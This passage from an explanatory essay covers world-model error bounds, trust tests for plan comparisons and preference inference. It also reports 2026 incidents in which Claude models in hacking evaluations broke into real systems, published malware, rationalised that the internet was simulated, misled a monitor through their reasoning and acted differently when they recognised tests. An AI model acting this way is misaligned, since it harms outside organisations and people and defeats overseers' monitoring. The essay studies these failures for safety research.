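Since the theorem counts even the tiniest inversion, the paper adds a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. The model's error, δ, is the largest amount of probability it assigns to the wrong next states after any action in any state. If a pipe has a 3 per cent chance of bursting and the model predicts 2 per cent, the error there is 0.01.

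The other ingredient is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead rewards still count for much. With rewards between 0 and 1, inversions larger than ε are impossible as long as the effective horizon does not exceed a limit H, called the safe horizon:

$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

The formula comes from the simulation lemma, in the tight version by Lobel and Parr. Write h for the effective horizon. The lemma limits how far the model can misjudge the value of any one policy:

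$$|J_T(\pi) - J_{T'}(\pi)| \le B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}$$

Suppose one policy scores more than ε higher than another in the first model and more than ε lower in the second. Then the gaps between the two models' scores for each policy must add up to more than 2ε. Neither gap can exceed B, so B must be larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. If the town's AI uses γ = 0.99 per day, its effective horizon is 100 days, and the guarantee requires a model that misplaces no more than about one ten-thousandth of the probability in any situation.

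These figures are strict partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the highest possible value, which equals the effective horizon, grows. A tolerance of 1 is therefore 9 per cent of the maximum at 11 steps and 1 per cent at 101. If the town instead accepts inversions of up to a tenth of the maximum, the same inequality gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 for an error of 0.0001.

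The original, looser lemma would have been of little use here. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it allows the values to differ by up to 495, even though no value can exceed 100. The tight bound limits the difference to 83.

The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because its worst case occurs in one small world. In terms of the town, that world has two wells, and each day of clean water earns 1. One well is safe, while each day of drawing from the other has a 1 per cent chance of permanently contaminating the whole supply. The AI's model has the two wells swapped, so its error is 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe well is worth 11 and the bad well 10, so the AI loses 1 by choosing the bad one. At an effective horizon of 101, the values are 101 and 50.5, so the AI loses half the achievable value through the same error. The loss is this large because the contamination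 is permanent and the AI takes the same misjudged risk every day.

Most errors do less harm than this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares some small invented models at γ = 0.9, using policies with a single adjustable probability. In one pair with an error of 0.81, the largest inversion was 0.66, although the bound allowed 8.79. In another pair, the error was smaller, at 0.64, but the largest inversion was 4.35, so the size of the error was a poor guide to the harm in these few examples.

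Planners seem to benefit from looking only a short way ahead and replanning after every step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. It attributes the small differences to the short horizon and constant replanning, and warns that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

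Pipes corrode over years, so an AI that counts only the next 11 days could favour a treatment that ruins the town's pipes, even if its predictions were perfect. If the residents care about their water ten years from now, lowering γ to suit a weak model replaces an error in the AI's predictions with an error in its values.

### Wrong in detail, right in ranking

The error δ gives all misplaced probability the same weight, even when the mistake makes no difference to anyone. Under value equivalence, a principle Christopher Grimm and colleagues formulated in 2020, only mistakes that affect value count. An AI can compute the value of a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the states that follow. Two models are value-equivalent, for a given set of value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both. A model can therefore predict the wrong next state and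 still be value-equivalent to the actual world, as long as the wrong state is exactly as good as the right one.

*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) applies this idea to a planner for simulated robots. The planner learns only from recordings and must reach whatever goal it is given. Each recording shows the number of steps d from any moment to a later one. If the later moment is the goal and each step has a reward of −1, the value of the earlier moment is −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state ten steps from the goal is worth about −9.6, and a state twenty steps away about −18.2. Hu and Xu trained their world model to predict states with the right values, without requiring those states to resemble what actually came next.

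On 17 datasets that gave the robot's state directly, the planner succeeded in 63.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.9 per cent for the strongest non-hierarchical baseline. On 13 datasets of camera images, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 per cent. The planner's model had an error in predicting the next compressed state that was orders of magnitude larger than that of a model trained to predict states. When Hu and Xu added state prediction to the training, this error shrank but the success rate fell.

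The gain over the baselines may also come from the planner keeping to actions like those in the recordings, where its model is most reliable. The fall in success after adding state prediction is better evidence that accurate detail can be a distraction. But if the values behind a model of this kind are wrong, the model can leave out things that matter. If the town's AI had built its model around chlorine and cloudiness, it could treat water with and without lead as interchangeable. If the residents later explained that lead matters, the AI could not rank its plans by the corrected standard, because its model would no longer represent the difference.

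### Which comparisons to trust

Average accuracy, then, does not settle whether an AI should rely on its model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, proved this in both directions. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two actions, while a model whose transitions are as wrong as possible can still give every policy exactly the right value. They therefore propose to test one comparison at a time. Let Ĵ be a policy's value in the model and ε(π) a limit on the model's error about policy π. A candidate policy π₁ then beats the current policy π₀ by at least

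$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_0) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_1) - \hat J(\pi_0) - \varepsilon(\pi_1) - \varepsilon(\pi_0)$$

The AI switches to the candidate only if the right-hand side is positive. Otherwise it gathers more evidence about the model. Suppose flushing the mains scores 2 points higher than replacing the filters in the model. If the model could be off by 1.5 points about each plan, flushing could actually be worse. If it could be off by only 0.5, flushing is at least 1 point better. Narrow leads take more tests to confirm. The number of tests grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead quadruples the number needed.

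Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on three benchmarks in which a language model must call software functions correctly. Average success rates were as follows:

| Language model | Acting alone | Always following the world model | Following it only when the test allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 50.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 50.7% | 92.0% |

The world model's advice was more uneven than the averages suggest. For Llama, always following it cut the success rate from 69.1 to 22.5 per cent on one benchmark but raised it from 56.3 to 63.2 per cent on another.

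The rule needs a limit on the model's error. One method Zhu and colleagues give for setting it is to collect comparisons whose true result is known, measure how far off the model was, and choose a limit that the error will exceed in at most, say, 5 per cent of new cases. This works if the new comparisons are of the same kind as the old ones, but a town that has never drawn water from a river has no earlier comparisons of that kind to use.

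*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's ranking of two actions is more reliable when it predicts a larger difference between them. The agent is a language model that carries out household tasks in a text game, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step it proposes several actions, and a second network, the critic, estimates the chance of eventual success from the situation that each action leads to. The researchers tested the critic by playing out the alternatives in the game. Among 195 pairs of actions with different results, the critic ranked 57 per cent correctly. Its accuracy was 53 per cent, close to guessing, in the half of pairs where its two estimates were closest, and 71 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart. In 12 of the pairs, one action succeeded in all three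 trials and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

In that test the critic saw the actual next situation, so the errors came from the critic. Gao and colleagues then had a world model predict the next situation instead. A majority vote among the proposals succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time. Picking the action with the best predicted result raised this to 66.4 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent when the critic saw the actual next situations. Predictions therefore gave most of the benefit. The world model exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of new observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed unfamiliar objects.

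A plan's wide lead over its rivals deserves less trust when a long search inside the model found the plan, because such a search favours plans that score high by mistake. The Doom controllers that put out fireballs also outscored their rivals in the learned copy of the game. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, compared a few actions that the agent had proposed for other reasons, and kept checking the predicted leads against real outcomes.

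They also found that a model can become less reliable without changing. In a harder text game built around school science experiments, they compared a fixed world model with one that kept learning from the agent's latest experience. Late in training, they looked at pairs of actions that had different results and where the preferred action had the widest lead. The preferred action was the better one in 53 to 64 per cent of these cases with the fixed model, compared with 88 to 93 per cent with the updated model. The agent's final success rate was 38.7 per cent in the single run with the fixed model and averaged 47.2 per cent over three runs with the updated one.

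The fixed model failed because the agent reached situations and took actions that the early data did not cover. Ha and Schmidhuber had found the same limit when they trained a model on recordings of random play, and they suggested alternating between practice in the model and new recordings from the game. A test of the model before deployment can therefore become out of date as the AI learns new ways to act. Regular updates address this only where the AI's mistakes do little enough harm that it can learn from them.

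### Finding the error behind a failure

After a plan fails, it helps to know whether to fix the planner or the model. Zhu and colleagues divide the loss into what the AI's planning procedure would have lost even with a perfect model and what the wrong model added. They proved that records of the AI's past actions cannot, in general, separate the two. Their proof describes a family of worlds in which everything the AI did and saw is identical, but the planner's share of the loss ranges from all of it to none. The worlds differ only in what the untried actions would have led to, so no analysis of the records can guarantee an error smaller than half the loss. If the river plan turns the water brown and the AI never tried the reservoir, someone has to test the reservoir to find out whether a better planner would have chosen it.

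*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the moments in a recorded failure when the difference between model and world caused it. The method replays the recording, substitutes the model's prediction for the actual event at some of the steps, lets the AI's policy continue from there, and compares the results. It credits each step with its average effect across many combinations of substitutions, known as the Shapley value. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with large blocks of time, discards those that have no effect, and divides the rest until single steps remain.

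In a demonstration with the video game Pong, a policy that scored 21 in the simulator scored 15 in a version where the screen went black at 15 random steps. Only two of these blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the lower score. The blackout at step 536 did not affect the score until step 600. The method found both in a recording of about 1,860 steps, while three rival methods did not.

Li and colleagues had planted those errors themselves, so their tests on learned world models are closer to the town's situation. Over 48 runs, a learned model of Pong overestimated the agent's score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 points after 2,000, so its errors added up instead of cancelling out. A model of a robot arm moving a cube predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that actually failed.

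In 14 Pong runs where the model's score was already wrong after 100 steps, replacing an average of 2.7 predicted transitions with real ones corrected it. Choosing the transitions by how wrong the predicted image looked required an average of 6.0 replacements. In one run, the model predicted that the ball would slip past the opponent at step 66, and replacing only the transition at step 61 with the real one corrected the score. The robot's failures were harder to trace to a few moments. Li and colleagues divided each episode into ten blocks, and replacing fewer than five of them was enough in only 18 of 45 cases.

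The method is sound only if a few errors cause most of the damage and shift the result in the same direction, which is more true of the Pong model than of the robot. It also needs a recording of the failure. In the town, that recording would exist only after the AI had carried out the bad plan, so the method could help prevent a second contamination but not the first.

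## Mistaking the actual world for a simulated one

An AI can correctly predict how computers, companies and people respond to its actions and still be wrong about whether the ones it is dealing with are real. If it mistakes the actual world for a simulated test, its model predicts that its actions will harm nobody. This error doesn't change the scores of harmless plans, but it removes the entire penalty for harm from the scores of harmful ones, so the AI overrates the most harmful plans the most.

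Suppose a plan gains g by finishing the task but does harm H if the setting is real, and the AI puts the probability that the setting is real at p. The plan's expected value is g − pH, so the AI prefers it to stopping when p is below g/H. If the harm is a hundred times the gain, the AI should stop once it sees more than a 1 per cent chance that the setting is real. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models continued in such a situation and harmed real organisations.

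### Seven runs that reached the real internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, the earliest from April. It described the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

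In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, in a run from January that the first review had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no other case as severe. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, gives the fuller account.

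Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but were given no limits on where to look. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines did have internet access. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

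| Model | Runs | Harm | What the model took its targets to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Machines built for the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took user data from a company's live service and deleted a user account in at least one run | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Parts of a simulated internet |
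| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | Other contestants' targets in a copy of the internet |

The public registry removed the malicious software within an hour, and Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. In July the company rated the Opus 4.7 runs as the most harmful, but by September it was most worried about the conduct of Mythos 5.

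Only two of the four models described their surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic reran the model from a point in the transcript, evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to quit, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

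These models are only partly value-learning AIs. Their training also rewarded them for completing tasks, and in these runs the goal of finding the flag came from the prompt. What the models had learned about harm was supposed to limit how they pursued that goal. Early in its run, Mythos 5 applied this limit correctly. It wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the software would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated and went ahead.

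### What the models took for signs of a simulation

The prompt gave the models good reason to start by believing that the target was simulated. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real. Mythos 5 added two reasons of its own: it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. In a later test of biased reasoning, a model whose idea of the present was out of date argued that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025.

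After that, Mythos 5 treated signs that it was in the real world as further signs of a good simulation. When it found many real internet addresses, it described "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors. No observation can refute the hypothesis of a simulation that can imitate anything. But the hypothesis should become less credible as the simulation it requires gets larger, because few testers would build a copy of the whole internet for one exercise.

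The research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens investigating whether its environment was real, whereas Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test. The research model found genuine security certificates, but replies seemed too fast for a real network and a well-known public data store was missing, so it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

### An honest mistake or a convenient one

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It said the models had been wrong about their situation, "arguably reasonably", because of what the prompt told them. If so, publishing the software was acceptable in the world as the models understood it, where it could hurt nobody, and the gap was entirely prediction error. Alternatively, the models may have come to believe the world was simulated because that belief let them continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security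 efforts* (2026) raised this possibility, which it called motivated reasoning, on 31 August. It also listed a second problem, recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The September investigation tried to tell the two readings apart by changing the evidence the models saw and checking whether their behavior changed too. Anthropic had earlier been confident about what Claude believed, based on what Claude wrote, but it withdrew that confidence.

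Some results are consistent with an honest mistake. When a single line stated plainly that a machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 per cent of reruns. The research model had originally stopped its attack unprompted when it recognised a real company. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point, but in every rerun where the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. When they offered it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty shortly after its original target had gone offline, it accepted every time.

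Weaker evidence affected what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Adding signs of reality just before it committed to publishing the software raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. One would expect this from an AI that gives little weight to harm to outsiders, because when H is small, stopping is worthwhile only if the AI is nearly certain that the internet is real. But Mythos 5 could also have written "might be real" when it considered the probability very small, so this result alone does not establish recklessness.

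A model can lower such a probability when it is asked to justify its actions. Asked for the chance that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5 per cent. The questioner pointed out that it had promised not to proceed against a real target and asked why it was proceeding. With no new evidence, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most. If the harm is a hundred times the gain, 5 per cent is a clear reason to stop, but continuing becomes defensible at 1 per cent. In cases where the model had admitted some risk and had to justify continuing, it switched to claiming there was none 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back 7 per cent of the time.

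Mythos 5 also became more confident that it was in a simulation as the evidence against this grew. Anthropic interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88 per cent of answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the software was released, at around action 1,400. The model also admitted possible harm more often in a note that it thought its operators would not read (27 per cent, compared with 13).

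Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said this of about 1 per cent of them. The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the copies had not read the prompt's claim that there was no internet access, which an honest reasoner would take into account, and because they were asked directly about something the original model often didn't consider. The prompt explains the fall in acknowledged risk less well, since it was there from the start.

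Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity with a tool that translates it into text, but the results were inconclusive. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the translated activity contained signs that the setting was real. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

In a second case that supports the same conclusion, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) found that this attempt did no real-world harm.

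Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attempt in a simulator. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, yet even with all 16 it attacked in every sample. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when given a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

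Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three Claude models. The replay was itself a simulation, so a model might have suspected this while it worked and not mentioned it when asked. Still, the answers were right, and an honest false belief should have appeared in them as well as in the actions.

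The research model's conduct fits an honest mistake fairly well, with some bias in how it weighed the evidence. Mythos 5's conduct is better explained by its believing what was convenient. The Doom controllers exploited errors that were already in a fixed world model, but Mythos 5 seems to have produced the error its plan depended on. Better information about the internet would have done little to prevent this, since separate copies of Mythos 5 already read the evidence correctly.

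Convenient reasoning can mislead overseers too. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, but it flagged about half when the written reasoning was removed from the transcript.

The investigation found no single cause. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, where "this is not real" is often true, and a model may come to assume it whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that the situation was not real. Anthropic had also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible from the final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers this a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, a version trained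 on a wider set of these exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the model finds a working connection, whereas a false claim that there is no internet access gives the model a reason to think the connection is simulated.

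### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce.

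In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 called the whole environment fake in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The models were right, since everything in the exercise was simulated. A harmful act by Opus 5 might therefore be the harmless result of recognising a poor simulation, or it might come from the kind of reasoning that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems. Anthropic could not tell how much each contributed. The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the newer models would mistake the real internet for a copy.

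### The false police tip

A model can behave badly on a real website without believing it is in a simulation. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

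Fortune does not report that the model believed it was in a simulation. The model may have treated the form as practice, which would be a related mistake, but Fortune gives no evidence of this. Anthropic attributes most of the cases it disclosed in October to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) rates them as much less severe than the summer's incidents. The tip is better evidence that the model failed to consider who would receive its form than that it had decided nobody would.

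### A laboratory test is also a modelled world

Developers face the reverse of Mythos 5's problem, since they observe a model in an artificial setting and have to predict what it will do in the actual world. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave. A model that solves a hard problem in a test has the ability, whatever it believes about the setting, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test.

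Let t be the share of test situations that a model takes for tests, and d the share of real situations that it takes for tests. It behaves badly at a rate b_T when it thinks it is in a test and b_R when it thinks the setting is real. If nothing else differs between the two settings, the rate of bad conduct in deployment exceeds the rate in testing by

$$(t - d)(b_R - b_T)$$

Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it thinks are real, and never mistakes a real situation for a test. Its developers will see it misbehave in 1 per cent of test runs, while its users will see it misbehave in 20 per cent of real situations.

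A test can also overstate how often a model does harm. If a model does harm in 30 per cent of the situations it takes for tests, and in no others, a test it always recognises will show a 30 per cent rate of harm. If it mistakes 1 per cent of real situations for tests, it will do harm in 0.3 per cent of real situations, which is still 3,000 in a million. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has correctly said that it is in a simulation.

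The direction of the error may depend on the kind of test the model thinks it is in. Mythos 5 attacked when it took its surroundings for a hacking exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspect an alignment test generally do not attack. Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replays, and they think this may be partly because it suspected such a test more often. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative.

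Developers have known about the problem for some time. Nine months before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip, Anthropic explained why it had not reported the model's full results on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in real situations.

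More realistic tests would reduce t, but the tests must also include the right situations. Anthropic's checks before release had never combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution, and they gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Such combinations may be rare. The six runs found in July were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. At that rate, a thousand runs drawn at random from the same mix would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one such run.

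## Learning the wrong values from a wrong model of people

An AI that knows its actions have real effects can still be wrong about whether people want those effects. To infer people's preferences from their choices, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce choices. People forget things, put things off and act on false beliefs, but the usual model assumes that they pick the best option available, perhaps with some random error. An AI that uses this model can predict people's choices well and still learn the wrong values, which is the inference error in the definition of the gap.

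### Good predictions, wrong preferences

Training rewards a model for predicting purchases but not for inferring the preferences behind them, because the data record only the purchases. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains when this is enough to get the preferences right. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true pattern in the data, then training finds that setting with enough data and under some technical conditions. If the model is misspecified, no such setting exists, and the one that predicts best can be wrong about anything the data do not show, including preferences.

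His example is a model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy, without data on the weather. Suppose a cold drink is worth 2 points more than a hot one on warm days and 2 points less on cold days, and half the days are warm. Under the logistic rule that reward models use, customers choose the cold drink 88 per cent of the time on warm days and 12 per cent on cold days. Over the year the choices split evenly, so the model infers that customers have no preference. Its forecast of the year's total sales is exact, but a shop that relied on the model might stock only hot drinks in July. If the data include something that happens to vary with temperature, the model may attribute customers' choices to that instead of the weather.

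More data of the same kind would not help. A straight line fitted to the curve y = x² has a slope of 1 if the points come from x between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if they come from x between 1 and 2, however many points there are. Steinhardt therefore suggests accepting an inferred value only if it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including ones that somebody has deliberately changed. He concedes that it is unclear how to train for this, because nobody has data from situations that never occurred.

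One reader of Steinhardt's essay replied that a capable AI would notice when its model fitted poorly and try others until one fitted. That would work for a model that leaves out the weather, because the omission shows up in daily sales, but not when several models fit the behaviour perfectly and imply different preferences.

### What an AI can misread about a person

Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, beginning with mistakes about what a person is able to do. If an AI believes that someone could have taken an action when she couldn't, it may infer that she preferred not to. In the town, a tenant whose lease forbids water filters would seem not to mind brown water if the AI didn't know about the lease. The AI may also have to work out from video what somebody did. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks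 him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind, but software that labels actions in video would have an assumption about that built in.

An AI can also learn the wrong values by misjudging what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps resetting passwords he has forgotten, an AI that assumes he remembers them will infer that he likes resetting them. If a town's residents don't know that there is lead in their water, they won't buy filters to remove it, and an AI that assumes they know will conclude that they don't mind drinking lead.

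Long-term plans are harder still. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 unit of utility by doing the work and gains R by finishing, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. Alice waits until the ninth day, whereas a fully rational person would do the task on the first day if R were clearly above 1, and otherwise never.

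Two models each had to infer R from her choices. One assumed that she was rational apart from some random error. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean that she didn't care about the task. When she finished the task on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it could explain her behaviour only as largely random. The other model allowed for the possibility that she was a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

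For a hyperbolic discounter, a delay of d days divides the weight of an outcome by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, the work has a value of −1, and the reward has a value of 2.4 and arrives the day after the work. Working today looks to Alice to be worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2, and working tomorrow looks to be worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she puts it off. She faces the same comparison the next day and puts it off again. On the last day the only alternative is to give up the reward, so she does the work.

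An AI can also mistake a sacrifice for a pleasure. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but if small errors elsewhere make it mispredict more than one day in a hundred, training will select the model that is wrong about her values.

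Scoring probabilities instead of counting correct guesses reduces this problem. Suppose the wrong model gives a 99 per cent probability to a boring task every day. It loses heavily on day 100, when the person doesn't do the task. Under the usual logarithmic score, the right model wins if it gives what actually happens each day a probability of at least 95 per cent. Steinhardt and Evans expected this kind of objection and thought it reasonable, but answered with a case from the history of language modelling. Models that predicted each word from the few before it outscored models built on the tree-shaped grammar that linguists favoured.

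The available data make plans harder to recognise. Internet services mostly hold short records of many people, and even their long records omit what happens offline. A log might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she was preparing for.

### Why simplicity does not separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI could not work out what a person wants even if it knew exactly how her environment works and what she would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all her rationality and irrationality. The AI knows only the resulting policy, p(R).

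For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. An AI therefore can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the AI then does, its loss would be at least half the maximum under some reward function it can't rule out.

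Scientists face a similar difficulty, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and they deal with it by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can turn the policy into several absurd pairs, which are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. A resident who buys filters and runs the tap after repairs, but sometimes forgets, could fit any of these descriptions:

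| How the resident chooses | What she wants | What an AI serving her might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, with some forgetfulness | Clean water | Keep the water clean |
| The same way whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything |
| By doing what is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what she does | Keep her buying filters |
| By doing what is least rewarding at that moment | To do anything else | Stop her from buying filters |
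| As in the first row, but with every aim reversed | Dirty water | Pollute the water |

The sensible description is more complex than the three below it, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. The last description is about as complex as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs. An AI that searched for a better-fitting model would find that all five fit perfectly.

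The argument about simplicity is only partly formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but nobody has settled what that means. Their conclusion is still persuasive because the absurd pairs are easy to construct. To infer preferences, an AI needs an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and it can't get this from the behaviour. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

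### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong a behavioural model can be before the learned values go wrong. They treat a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. The learner assumes the model f, but the person actually behaves according to g. Given unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R\*), where R\* is the person's true reward function, and settles on a reward function R̂ that explains this policy under its own assumption:

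$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

The error is harmless if R̂ is always equivalent to R\*. Skalse and Abate use a lenient standard, on which the two must have the same best policies, and a strict one, on which they must rank all policies in the same order. They apply both to the three behavioural models that researchers use most:

- Optimality assumes that the person always acts in the best way.
- Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks better actions.
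- Maximal causal entropy assumes that the person maximises her reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for varying her actions.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
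| Maximal causal entropy | Those where the model would produce the same behaviour from some reward function with the same best policies | Only a wrong α |

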